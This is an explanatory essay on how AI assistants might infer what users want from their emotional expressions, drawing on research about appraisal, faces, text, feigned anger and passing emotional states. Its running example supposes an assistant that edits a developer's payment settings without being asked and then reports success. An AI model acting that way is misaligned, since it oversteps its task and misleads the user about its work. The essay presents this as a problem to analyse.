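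Expressions also reveal whom a person blames. In *Deriving meaning from others' emotions*, van Doorn, van Kleef and van der Pligt (2015) asked 179 people to imagine a friend describing a car accident angrily, regretfully or with no emotion mentioned. On a seven-point scale, participants rated another person's responsibility at 4.7 when the friend was angry, 3.9 when no emotion was mentioned and 3.4 when the friend was regretful. The story didn't specify who caused the accident, so the anger alone shifted the blame. In a separate study, participants took anger as a sign of injustice, while disappointment made them more willing to help.

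Other results suggest that people are less orderly than the formula implies. In *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions*, Terada, de Melo and colleagues (2025) used a Bayesian model to estimate how much a player in the same game cared about the other's payoff. Across 711 participants, these estimates correlated with the participants' own ratings of the player at only 0.36. *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotions* reports that a partner's expressions strongly affected how people felt during the game, whereas the partner's earlier decisions strongly affected what they chose. *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* reports that people combine facial and situational evidence only to a limited extent, which varies from person to person.

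### What an observer must think people can want

In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) modelled the forward step, from wants to emotions. They used a British game show in which two players secretly choose to split a pot of money or steal it. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, they get nothing. The model infers a player's preferences and beliefs from the choice, computes how the player would appraise the result, and predicts 20 emotions, including guilt, envy and relief.

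A model in which players cared only about money could not match observers' predictions. For nearly every emotion, the model also had to include social preferences, such as wanting a fair result or a good reputation. An assistant can infer only the wants it considers possible, so one that assumed developers want only working code would have the same problem. It could not explain why the developer was furious even though the test passed, and would have to conclude that she was having a terrible day.

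These studies mostly test how observers reason, not whether they are right. Grace is fictional, and Wu and colleagues designed her expressions to fit the desires they had given her. Ethan was a computer character with no wants of his own. Houlihan and colleagues say they did not test whether the observers or the model were accurate. A system that copied human observers perfectly would also copy their mistakes.

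Houlihan and colleagues cite one result that uses people's reports of their own emotions. Given human ratings of 25 appraisals for each of 6,000 real events, a simple classifier picked the emotion the person had reported, out of 14 options, 51% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing. This suggests that appraisals are connected to emotions, but it tests predicting emotions from appraisals and doesn't show how often an observer could infer what those people wanted.

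### Why valence is not preference

Suppose two users receive the same repair, and it is worth 5 to each of them. One expected a repair worth 9, and the other expected one worth 4. The prediction error is the outcome minus the expectation:

- 5 − 9 = −4, so the first user is upset.
- 5 − 4 = +1, so the second user is pleased.

Their preferences may still be identical. Both would choose this repair over one worth 4 and give it up for one worth 6.

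In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge et al., 2014), people repeatedly rated their happiness while gambling for small sums. Recent expectations and prediction errors explained the ratings, but total earnings did not. The result held in a smartphone version with 18,420 players. Observers also seem to consider expectations when judging how other people feel. When Ong and colleagues asked participants to judge how a gambler felt, the judgments depended on both the amount won and how it compared with the gamble's expected value. Participants also expected gamblers to react more strongly to bad surprises than to good ones.

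A system that treats valence as preference can therefore rank outcomes in the wrong order. If the first user expects a repair worth 9 and gets one worth 7, he is disappointed. If the second expects 4 and gets 5, she is pleased. The system would conclude that the worse repair was better. To avoid this, it has to add the prediction error back to the expectation: 9 − 2 = 7 for the first user, and 4 + 1 = 5 for the second. It can estimate expectations from the user's instructions and from what it has told the user. When the assistant reported success, it raised the developer's expectations, so the report caused some of her anger. If it had admitted at once that it had edited the payment settings, she might have been less angry about the same edit.

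Enthusiasm is especially misleading here. Someone who has never used a coding assistant may be thrilled that its code runs at all, while an experienced user who gets better code complains about its structure. Distress has a different weakness, because its cause often has nothing to do with the assistant. If a user writes in tears that she did not get a job, she probably wanted it. But she may write the same message whether she wants advice, comfort or only to tell someone, so the message barely helps distinguish between these.

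### Is an outburst a choice?

Jeon and colleagues extend the Boltzmann rule to many kinds of feedback by treating whatever a person does as a choice, even if the person never thought of it as one. This requires an option set, which contains everything the person could have done instead, and a grounding, which translates each option into something the robot could do. The grounding is needed because the reward is defined only for the robot's behaviour.

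Suppose someone panics and switches a robot off. They could have done nothing and let it carry on, so the robot can infer that they preferred it to stop where it was, and avoid the same mistake next time.

Praise and punishment are closer to the developer's case. Jeon and colleagues translate praise into what the robot did and punishment into what the person expected it to do, because experiments show that people judge robots relative to their expectations. The rule becomes:

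P(praise) = exp(β × actual) / [exp(β × actual) + exp(β × expected)]

With β set to 1, the user who expected 9 and got 5 gives praise about 2% of the time, and the user who expected 4 and got 5 does so about 73% of the time. An angry message leaves out what the developer would have preferred. The model assumes she would have preferred what she expected, but the assistant still has to guess what that was. She may have expected it to ask first, or to find a repair that did not involve the payment settings.

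The model doesn't handle the capitals well. The developer could have typed "put the file back" in lowercase. If both versions translate into the same behaviour, restoring the file, they have the same reward, and the Boltzmann rule makes them equally probable whatever she wants. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so under this model her tone is no evidence about what she wants.

One way to repair this is to translate capitals into a stronger demand, such as restoring the file and never touching it again, but then someone has to justify that translation. The other is to treat the type of feedback as a choice too, which Jeon and colleagues call "meta-choice". A person who switches a robot off could have corrected it instead, so switching it off suggests that a correction would not have been enough. Similarly, a developer who shouts could have explained the problem calmly.

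She may or may not have chosen to shout. Hoegen, Gratch and colleagues (2019), in *Signals of Emotion Regulation in a Social Dilemma*, point out that people know their expressions influence others and may control them strategically. A developer who has noticed that capitals make the assistant more careful may use them while calm. But people also swear at their screens after closing the session, when it can't affect anything the assistant does. On the choice model, this swearing reveals nothing, because the assistant behaves the same whether or not they swear. On the appraisal model, it is unusually good evidence, because their beliefs and desires caused it and they had nothing to gain from it.

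Jeon and colleagues accept that their approach will not suit every type of feedback. The model that Wu and colleagues used for the powder experiments suggests how to combine the two approaches. They assumed that Grace acts to get what she wants, but only that her facial expressions have causes. Similarly, an assistant could treat the developer's order to restore the file as a choice and her capitals mainly as a symptom. This seems the most reasonable approach, because the assistant can learn from her tone without assuming she chose it for a purpose.

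### What intensity shows about strength

So far, the developer has been either angry or calm, but anger comes in degrees. Suppose that 45% of developers who care strongly become furious at an unrequested edit and 15% become mildly annoyed, while 5% of the others become furious and 15% become mildly annoyed. Fury then raises the probability that she cares strongly from 0.40 to 0.86, but mild annoyance leaves it at 0.40, so in this example her anger is evidence only when it is intense.

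Intensity is most useful for comparing one person's reactions with each other. If the developer is furious about the payment settings and only mildly annoyed about a renamed variable, her typing habits can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both cases. She probably cares more about the settings. But other things may differ too:

- **Expectation.** The further an outcome falls short of what she expected, the stronger her reaction is likely to be.
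- **Surprise.** Wu and colleagues suggest that observers may have read surprise on Grace's face as a sign of stronger happiness or unhappiness.
- **Near misses.** Participants in a gambling study by Ong and colleagues thought that people would feel worse if they had come very close to a better result. A repair that fails only the last test may be more infuriating than one that fails them all.
- **Blame.** She may be angrier about a trivial change that she had forbidden than about a serious one that she had never mentioned.

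A single score also leaves out a lot. Ong, Soh and colleagues (2019), in *Applying Probabilistic Programming to Affective Computing*, give the example of a man whose anger is 6 out of 7. The score does not show what he is angry at, or whether he will forget it by evening or resent it for life.

Comparing different people is much harder. Suppose the intensity of an expression equals a person's expressiveness multiplied by the size of the setback. One developer has an expressiveness of 3 and suffers a setback of 2, and another has an expressiveness of 1 and suffers a setback of 6. Both show an intensity of 6, although the second has lost three times as much. Watching them for longer can show that the first developer minds one edit twice as much as another, but not how much she minds either, because she would react the same way if she were twice as expressive and all her setbacks were half as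 large. The Boltzmann rule has the same limitation, because choices depend only on β multiplied by the reward.

Other evidence can help, such as how much time each developer would give up to prevent the edit. But an hour may be worth more to one than to the other, so any comparison still needs an assumption about what counts as equal.

People treat intensity as information about how much someone wants. De Melo and colleagues cite research in which negotiators conceded more to angry opponents because they inferred that those opponents were aiming high. *Emotion expression and cooperation under collective risks* also describes expressions in negotiation as often communicating a person's aspirations and level of demand. But how much someone demands may differ from how much they would lose without it. For example, one developer might insist in capitals that the assistant indent code with spaces,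 while a colleague politely asks for tabs because her screen reader handles them better. An assistant that took intensity as a measure of need would side with the first developer, even though the colleague needs her choice more.

### Tests of language models

Yeo and Jaidka tested whether language models can reason about emotions in both directions. In the forward direction, from situation to emotion, models read 432 short stories based on the prisoner's dilemma and picked which of six emotions the main character would feel. The stories were set in a game show, a business deal or a relationship, and varied in what each person chose, whether the result was fair and who was accountable. The models' answers agreed with appraisal theory in 52% to 58% of cases, compared with about 17% for guessing. Outcome and fairness influenced their ratings of the character's emotions, but accountability hardly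 did. Some models, such as Google's Gemma 7B, rated anger as high whenever a story mentioned unfairness, even if the character had done well.

In the backward direction, 150 prompts gave only the character's emotion, and the models had to infer what had happened and how the character saw it. They could tell that joy goes with getting what one wants and anger with not getting it. But they tended to link anger, disappointment and regret to the same outcome, in which the character cooperated and the partner did not. They also struggled to connect emotions with who was responsible. An assistant with this weakness would recognize that the developer disliked the edit, but not whether she blamed the assistant, herself or nobody.

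Yeo and Jaidka took their correct answers from appraisal theory rather than from people who had been in these situations, so a model could be marked wrong for an answer that was true of real people. The four models were also small systems from 2024 and early 2025, far weaker than the assistants of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. A better test would show a current model real coding sessions in which a user got angry, once with the original messages and once with calm rewordings. Researchers would ask the model what the user wanted and compare its answers with what the user said the next day.

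## Noise, error and pretence: how well expressions track feelings

Reverse appraisal depends on how closely expressions follow feelings. An assistant could know exactly what makes people angry and still mistake a calm message for a furious one. Expressions can fail to match feelings in three ways, and people tend to call all three noise.

Random variation in how people express feelings weakens the evidence but does not bias it in one direction. The developer may type in capitals one day and not the next, though she is equally angry on both. Suppose some software flags 80% of angry messages and 10% of calm ones, whoever wrote them. In the earlier example, 60% of developers who care strongly about files they did not ask the assistant to change get angry at an unrequested edit, compared with 20% of the others. The software would flag 52% of those who care strongly and 24% of the rest. The likelihood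 ratio falls from 3 to about 2.2, and one flag raises the probability that she cares strongly from 0.40 to 0.59 instead of 0.67. Collecting more messages makes up for this loss.

Systematic misreading pushes estimates in a consistent direction. Suppose the developer writes tersely, the software flags half of the calm messages from people who write like her, and she does not care about those files. Over 20 unrequested edits, it will flag about 11 of her replies. If it uses the figures for everyone else, it will put the probability that she cares strongly at 98%. With the right figures for terse writers, the same 20 replies would lower the probability to 24%. Without those figures, more messages from her would move the estimate further toward the wrong answer.

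People adjust their deliberate displays of emotion to how others respond to them. A developer might type in capitals while calm, for example, to make the assistant more careful. Other users hide their disappointment out of politeness, writing "great, thanks!" about a repair that let them down. Ti and Yang's *Book Review* (2021) of a volume on emotional expression similarly notes that people sometimes smile to mask negative feelings. A company could measure how often its users feign or hide feelings and correct for it, but the correction will soon be out of date if users adapt to it.

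### Faces

Many people believe that certain emotions each have their own facial expression, such as a scowl for anger. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for six emotions. They examined how often people make the predicted face when they feel the emotion (reliability) and how rarely they make it otherwise (specificity). The largest analysis they cite covers 47 studies and 3,599 participants. On average, the intensity of the face correlated with the measure of emotion at 0.32, and people made the predicted face in only 19% of emotional episodes.

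How strongly a scowl indicates anger depends on how often people scowl when they aren't angry, as well as on that 19%. If they scowl in 2% of other episodes, the likelihood ratio is 9.5 and a scowl is strong evidence of anger. If they scowl in 15% of other episodes, because they are concentrating or the sun is in their eyes, the ratio is about 1.3 and a scowl is weak evidence. Most of the studies did not report how often people scowled when they weren't angry. In both cases, the absence of a scowl is poor evidence of calm, because people don't scowl in most angry episodes.

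A later meta-analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), found weaker links. The average effect size for emotions occurring with the full predicted expression was 0.13, rising to 0.23 when partial expressions also counted. The intensity of the reported emotion correlated with the intensity of the facial expression at 0.30. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

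A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. It pointed out that the association is as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects reported in earlier meta-analyses of social and personality psychology. This is good evidence that faces and feelings are related, but it is less useful to an assistant watching one developer through a webcam, because a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation in intensity.

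Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) made the strongest case that faces track feelings, in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*. They collected 45,231 recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, along with the viewers' reports of what they felt. One American viewer's face predicted the average American's feelings about a video with a correlation of only 0.26, and the correlation for Japan was 0.14. When they averaged the expressions of many viewers, the correlations rose to 0.70 for the United States and 0.80 for Japan.

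Random variation behaves this way, and the result is useful to a company that wants to know whether a new release annoys people, but not to an assistant with one user. A face may still reveal more about a person's feelings than the low figures for single faces suggest, because people react differently to the same video. About 70% of what expressions explained about individuals' reported feelings was specific to that individual. Cowen and colleagues could not say how accurately a face reveals one person's experience, because they did not know how consistently people rated themselves. They had also told participants to use their faces expressively, after some people in a pilot said they had held back.

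Faces may follow situations more closely than feelings. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020) analysed 6 million videos from 144 countries. The links between 16 expressions and settings such as weddings or sporting competitions were 70% preserved across 12 regions of the world. This consistency may not reflect shared feelings, since a guest may smile at a wedding because guests are supposed to smile. Observers also rely on the setting to interpret a face. *Context Reconsidered* shows a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams's face just after she beat her sister at the 2008 US Open, and viewers interpret her expression differently once they see the whole photograph.

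Video calls are closer to the situation of an assistant with a camera. In *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, researchers led speakers to feel anger, joy or sadness. The speakers' reported anger differed strongly between the three conditions, but the anger on their faces did not. Their faces showed about as much joy in the anger condition as in the joy condition. A system that watched only their faces would have missed the anger and might have judged the angry speakers to be satisfied.

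### Words

Most assistants see text, so it matters more whether readers can tell what a writer feels. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* with 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions, if any, each post expressed. Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. The researchers scored these labels against the writers' own using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a reader finds most of the emotions the writer marked without adding many others. Readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer scored 0.32, less similar readers 0.28 and the language models 0.40.

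Choosing from 28 options is hard, but readers also struggle with shorter lists. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, used six emotions and 7,200 posts that combined text and images, and had three readers label each of 1,440 posts. Readers agreed with each other more (0.57) than with the post's author (0.47). A majority vote should have removed many of their mistakes if those mistakes were independent, but it scored only 0.48, so much of the error must be shared. The gap was wider for joy, where agreement was 0.82 among readers and 0.58 between readers and authors.

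Bagdon and colleagues also asked readers to judge how the author had seen the event behind the post. Overall, readers did about as well as someone who gave the average answer every time, though they were better at judging whether the event was pleasant or helped the author's goals. A small model trained on the posts did somewhat better overall, but it predicted whether the author held others responsible little better than the average answer did. This is a serious weakness for reverse appraisal, because blame separates anger from disappointment or regret. Readers did better when they understood the event. An assistant has an advantage here because it can look up what happened, such as which file it changed.

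People seem to overestimate anger in particular when they judge what others feel. According to PsyPost's *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets* (2023), Brady and colleagues messaged people within 15 minutes of their posting a political tweet and asked how outraged they had been. The 650 observers who judged these tweets saw more outrage than the 333 authors reported, but did not overestimate happiness. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a processing error had duplicated some observations, and reproduced all the reported effects after correcting it.

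Political tweets are an extreme case, and an angry message to a coding assistant has no audience of opponents. But if the pattern holds for such messages too, a company that learns from readers' labels will overestimate how much its users hated an edit, but not how much they loved one. It would then make its assistant too cautious, and would seem to have evidence in its logs for doing so.

### What models learn from outside readers

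A model trained on observers' labels will learn the observers' mistakes. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) tested a model that describes the emotions of people working with a robot. Its descriptions had a similarity of 0.860 to those of human observers in one study, but only 0.693 to people's own reports in another. Both the observers and the model would describe a developer as angry if she scowled at her screen while concentrating.

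El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested speech and text models on people who had rated their own emotions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the models' agreement with speakers in unscripted monologues was about 0.3 on valence and near zero on activation, meaning how calm or excited someone is. The best audio model had reached 0.48 against outside listeners' ratings of activation in the same recordings. It could therefore partly predict the listeners' ratings, but these differed from what the speakers reported.

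This weakens the case for measuring how much someone cares by how intensely they express it. A raised voice may not show how excited the speaker is. The studies do not test capital letters, but a company that uses capitals to measure how strongly people feel needs evidence that they are a better measure than voices.

In the same experiments, agreement on valence rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when a statement mattered a great deal to the speaker, and fell to near zero for trivial content in the monologues. The exact figures are uncertain because one of the language models being tested also judged how much each statement mattered, and the researchers checked only a tenth of those judgments by hand. If the pattern is real, an assistant would read users' feelings more accurately when they write about a lost job or a broken payment system than when they complain about a comma.

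Text can also change when feelings do not. In the pilot trial *GenAI-DBT* (2026), the language of people using a chatbot that taught mindfulness skills became more positive than that of people using a general chatbot, but the two groups' ratings of their own mood did not differ significantly. A small trial could easily miss a real difference in mood, but the result is a reason not to judge a conversation by how cheerful its last message sounds.

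Some of these limits will shrink as models improve. Li and colleagues used models from 2024, and Bagdon and colleagues used a fairly small one. A stronger model may pick up hints that these missed, but it cannot recover what the writer left out. For example, one writer in Li and colleagues' study introduced a pet dove in two flat sentences and a smiley, and meant them to express love, excitement and optimism.

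Writers' own reports of their feelings are not a perfect standard either. As Barrett and colleagues point out, people may be unaware of an emotion or unable to put it into words, and no bodily measure can settle the matter, because none reliably distinguishes one emotion from another. Li and colleagues also found that some writers marked their own clearly emotional posts as neutral. If the developer types in capitals and then says she was never angry, she may be right, or she may have been angry without realising it. The earlier test, whether a system's reading of her mood improves its predictions of her later choices, is more useful for a system meant to learn her preferences.

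### Unequal readings

Errors that differ between groups are worse than errors that affect everyone equally, because they change whose wishes count. Mauersberger, Hareli and Hess (2026), in *The effects of physical emotion intensity and perceived emotions*, blended sad and angry faces in steps of 10% and asked participants to call each blend sad or angry. Participants were equally likely to choose either label at 53.13% anger for men's faces and 57.37% for women's. They would therefore tend to call a face that is 55% angry "angry" if it is a man's and "sad" if it is a woman's.

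The gap of about four points hardly matters for clear expressions, but it can matter much more for ambiguous ones. Suppose, for simplicity, that every observer switches labels exactly at those thresholds. If people's expressions were spread evenly across the range from sad to angry, observers would call 47% of the men and 43% of the women angry. If the expressions were spread evenly between 50% and 60% anger, they would call 69% of the men and 26% of the women angry. Mauersberger and colleagues note that everyday expressions tend to be ambiguous or blended, so the second case may not be rare.

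The label matters because anger and sadness imply different things about what someone wants. Observers infer from anger that someone broke a rule and that the angry person can do something about it, and from sadness that the person feels unable to act. A system trained on observers' labels would tend to treat the man's complaint as a demand to change the product and the woman's as a need for comfort. If only demands count as votes, men with ambiguous expressions would get more than twice as many votes as women with the same expressions. Mauersberger and colleagues suggest that stereotypes or the shape of men's faces may explain the difference. Earlier work by Hess suggests that expectations about ethnic groups can also affect how observers judge the person expressing an emotion.

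Readers also judge a writer's feelings more accurately when they share the writer's background. When Li and colleagues took a majority vote among readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race, the median post scored 0.29, compared with 0 among readers who differed on at least two of these. The study was too small to show which trait mattered most. A company whose labellers all come from one group will therefore understand some of its users better than others. Telling the language models about the writer's background made almost no practical difference.

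Cultural differences in how strongly people express emotion can distort measures of enthusiasm in the same way. Cowen and colleagues found that facial expressions of joy, amusement, disgust and romance were over 60% more pronounced in the North American and European countries they studied than in Japan. Suppose 100 American testers each enjoy feature A by 10 units, and 100 Japanese testers each enjoy feature B by 15. If the Americans' expressions are 1.6 times as strong for the same enjoyment, A scores 1,600 and B scores 1,500. The company builds A, although the testers enjoyed B more.

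A company can correct for differences in how groups express their feelings if it knows about them. A model trained on American faces could barely predict what Japanese viewers felt, with a correlation of 0.01. After Cowen and colleagues adjusted each country's expressions for its own average and spread, the correlation was 0.67. But if an assistant works worse in Japanese, its Japanese users may be angrier on average, and subtracting their average would hide that anger. Only other evidence, such as how often the assistant fails at the same task in each language, can show whether a group expresses more or has more to be angry about.

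### When anger pays

Negotiators concede more to angry opponents because they infer that those opponents have high targets. Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead (2004) found this in negotiations through a computer, where an angry opponent won larger concessions than a happy one. The inference was reasonable given the evidence, but it meant that an opponent could also win concessions by faking anger.

Showing anger doesn't always help people get what they want. *How do Faces Influence Behavior?* (Zhang and Winkielman, 2026) describes a study of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Players accepted fewer offers from proposers with angry faces. Someone who bullies a colleague also risks losing the colleague's help. Feigning anger is much less risky when the target is an AI assistant that never refuses, holds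 a grudge or walks away.

Suppose the assistant checks its work twice for angry users and once for everyone else. Some users will notice that their angriest messages get the best results, and because typing in capitals is easy, they will start doing it when they are calm. They don't have to plan a deception, because people repeat what works. Suppose also that before anyone learned this, 60% of users who cared strongly wrote angrily and 20% of the others did, a ratio of 3. If half of the people who would have stayed calm now write angrily too, the figures become 80% and 60%, and the ratio drops to about 1.3. If all of them do, the ratio is 1 and anger is no longer evidence that a user cares strongly.

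The company now has two bad options. If the assistant keeps the old ratio, it will estimate the probability that an angry user cares strongly at 0.67 when the correct figure is 0.47, and it will waste its extra checks. If it adopts the new ratio, it will largely ignore anger, even when it is sincere. A better detector of angry messages cannot help, because messages that feign anger are also angry in tone.

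The negotiation experiments support only the first part of this argument, that people yield to anger, and do not show how many users would learn to feign it. If the benefit is small or hard to notice, most people will not bother, and the ratio may stay near 3 for years. The danger is greatest where the reward is large and visible, such as a refund or a way around a refusal, because a few users can discover that feigning anger works and tell others.

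### Signals that are hard to fake

Even expressions thought to be involuntary, and so reliable whatever the assistant does, can be poor evidence of feelings. The standard example is the "Duchenne" smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes and supposedly appears only with real happiness. Barrett and colleagues cite studies in which people who were not happy produced it on purpose. They also describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other made a Duchenne smile, and whether a winner was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the winner reported being.

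Even an expression that accurately reflects a feeling is of little use if it seldom appears. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* describes an experiment in which people watched a terrifying scene from *The Shining*. One of the 14 viewers who reported only disgust made the predicted face, and none of the 11 who reported surprise did.

Barrett and colleagues compared studies of posed and spontaneous facial expressions and found that the posed ones matched the stereotypes better. *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople* reports a similar result: participants showed all the target emotions clearly when working from photographs, but only happiness and surprise when working from scenarios. Software that looks for a stereotypical scowl may therefore rate a user who is pretending to be angry as angrier than one who is furious. Text offers even fewer involuntary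 signs. Typing errors and abrupt replies might count, but anyone can make a typing error on purpose.

Signals that take effort are more promising, provided the effort is too much for people who don't mean them. Suppose an extra check is worth ten minutes of effort to a developer who cares strongly and three minutes to one who does not. If asking for it means writing a five-minute explanation, only the first will ask. The assistant also learns from the explanation what to look for, which it can't learn from a message typed in capitals. But writing for five minutes is harder for someone who is exhausted, types with difficulty or is working in a second language. A company that required the explanation would filter out pretenders, but also some of the people who most need the check.

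### The price for sincere users

Discounting anger because some users fake it is unfair to those who do not. A developer who has a real grievance and has never exaggerated to an assistant is taken less seriously because other people exaggerate. Expressing more anger does not solve her problem, since people who fake anger can do the same.

When an assistant wrongly doubts that a user is angry, how much she loses depends on what else it knows. Suppose the log shows that she had forbidden an edit and the assistant made it anyway. If the assistant restores files for everyone in that situation, it will restore hers without having to judge whether her anger is real. The loss is greater for people whose tone is the only evidence they give. A user who writes only that everything is ruined may be unable to explain further, and an assistant that suspects she is pretending could fail someone in serious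 trouble. Asking a kind question of someone who is pretending does little harm by comparison, so the assistant should require much less evidence before it asks than before it grants a refund.

The unfairness shrinks further if the assistant gives calm users whatever it would give angry ones. If a polite request for a second check works as well as an angry one, nobody gains by shouting, and most people who still shout are really angry. Their anger stays informative only while the assistant uses it to decide where to look and what to ask, not who gets more help.

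## Passing states: when a wish made in strong emotion should count

Suppose the developer orders the assistant to delete the whole project, and the assistant knows that her anger is sincere and that she means the order. She may still think differently tomorrow, so the assistant has to decide whether to follow today's wish.

A hot state is a temporary condition, such as rage, craving or elation, that changes what a person wants while it lasts. Wishes can also come and go without a hot state. Armstrong's example of wanting cereal in the morning and curry at lunch involves a single, stable preference. At breakfast the person can happily order the curry for lunch, and at lunch he doesn't think his breakfast was a mistake. The developer's instruction to delete the project is different if, both before and after her outburst, she would say that no amount of anger is a good reason to delete it.

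A wish made in a hot state is most doubtful when it decides what happens after the state has passed. A hungry person who wants dinner now is responding sensibly to a need. But if he does the week's shopping while hungry, he will eat most of that food when he is in a different state, and his hunger is a poor guide to what he will want then.

### How hot states change what people want

Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, groups hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, cravings, moods and emotions as "visceral factors". These are pleasant or, more often, unpleasant in themselves, and they change how attractive other things are. Anger, for example, is usually unpleasant and makes aggressive acts more appealing. Tastes, by contrast, change slowly, through experience and reflection, and a change in taste permanently alters a person's behaviour.

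Loewenstein considers it rational to take visceral factors such as pain into account, for example by using painkillers. When these factors are weak, people mostly do this well, as when someone who is slightly sleepy goes home early. When they are stronger, people struggle to control themselves, and at the extreme they may not decide at all, as when a driver falls asleep at the wheel.

As a state grows stronger, it narrows a person's attention to whatever would relieve it, to the present, and to themselves. The enraged developer may think mostly about the relief of deleting the project, less about next month's release, and hardly at all about the colleagues who also need the code. But a state makes people more impatient only for things connected with it. Loewenstein expects a hungry person to be impatient for food but no more impatient than anyone else for money. An assistant that ignored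 everything the developer said for an hour would therefore go too far, because her anger at the project may not affect her judgment of an unrelated invoice.

He writes the value of an option as v(x, α, t), where x is the option, α is the strength of the state and t is the delay before the person gets the option. When t is zero, a stronger state widens the gap between the value people act on and the value they think they should act on. When the option is delayed, the gap nearly disappears. For example, people can put the alarm clock across the room at night because they do not yet feel the pain of getting up.

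People in one state also misjudge what they will want in another, which psychologists call the hot-cold empathy gap. After a huge dinner, people say they will skip breakfast, then eat it as usual the next morning. Loewenstein argues that people make the same mistake about each other. A calm rater may underestimate how much the developer's anger contributed to her order.

### Hunger and next week's snack

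Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, measured how much a passing state affects decisions about the future. They offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack for delivery a week later. The employees chose between fruit and unhealthy snacks such as chocolate bars and crisps. Some chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry, and others just after lunch. Read and van Leeuwen told half of each group that the snack would arrive in the late afternoon and the other half that it would arrive just after lunch, which made four groups of 50.

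| When choosing | At delivery | Chose an unhealthy snack in advance | Of those who chose fruit, switched at delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 82% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 82% |
| Hungry | Full | 44% | 69% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 62% |

Hunger at the time of choosing raised the share of unhealthy choices by 22 percentage points among people who would be hungry at delivery, and by 18 points among those who would be full. It should have made no difference, since nobody would eat the snack for a week. Participants also took their future hunger into account. Expecting to be hungry at delivery raised the share by 34 points among those who chose while hungry and by 30 among those who chose while full.

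If anger works the same way, the developer's order reflects partly what she will want next week and partly how she feels now. That would be a reason to trust it less, but not to dismiss it. The comparison is rough, because an office worker's hunger before dinner is much milder than rage. Read and van Leeuwen also varied the time of day rather than hunger itself, so late-afternoon tiredness may explain some of the difference.

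When the researchers came back with the snacks, they let everyone choose again. About 70 of the 99 people who had ordered fruit took an unhealthy snack instead, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. Even people who were full both times often switched away from fruit. An empathy gap cannot explain this, because they had made the first choice in the same state.

Read and van Leeuwen attribute the switch to the extra weight people give to immediate benefits. Suppose fruit brings a benefit of 25 at once and 200 later, while chocolate brings 100 at once and 100 later, and a person counts every later benefit at half its value. If the snack is in front of him, chocolate wins by 150 to 125. If both snacks are a week away, he halves all the benefits, and fruit wins by 112.5 to 100. Deleting the project is like choosing the chocolate, because the relief comes at once and most of the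 harm comes later. The developer might therefore delete it even after much of her anger has faded.

### What users regret after a conversation

AI assistants now help people act on such wishes within seconds. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not their own, or act against their values.

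One language model removed conversations that were plainly irrelevant, such as purely technical work. Another, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from none to severe for each type of risk. For actions, "none" means the assistant helps users clarify their goals while the users stay in charge, and "severe" means users hand over many decisions in different parts of their lives. More than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's, though this is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

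Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. The study did not measure hot states directly. Its closest category is "vulnerability", which includes acute distress and crises. Disempowerment potential was more common when users seemed more vulnerable.

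To see whether users liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Overall, 79.8% of ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for all three types of risk. But it was well below average when users had apparently acted against their values or adopted value judgments that were not their own.

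In one group of about 50 cases, users sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that the assistant had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately, saying things such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These users disowned what they had asked for, which suggests that a passing wish had overridden a more lasting one.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. The messages often led to rejection or blocking, so some users may have regretted the result rather than the wish, and might have been happy with the same message if it had worked. Sharma and colleagues also identified such cases partly by looking for expressions of regret, so the low ratings from these users are not surprising.

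In another group of about 50 cases, people came to believe in conspiracies or other distorted accounts of reality, and some acted on these beliefs by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Unlike the earlier group, most of them expressed no regret and still held the beliefs, and conversations of this type were rated better than average. People have to notice a mistake to regret it, and a false belief can prevent that. Others may regret what they did but never return to tell the assistant. Regret already needs a normative assumption to count as evidence, and it is also an incomplete test, so an assistant that hears no complaint has learned little about whether it was right to comply.

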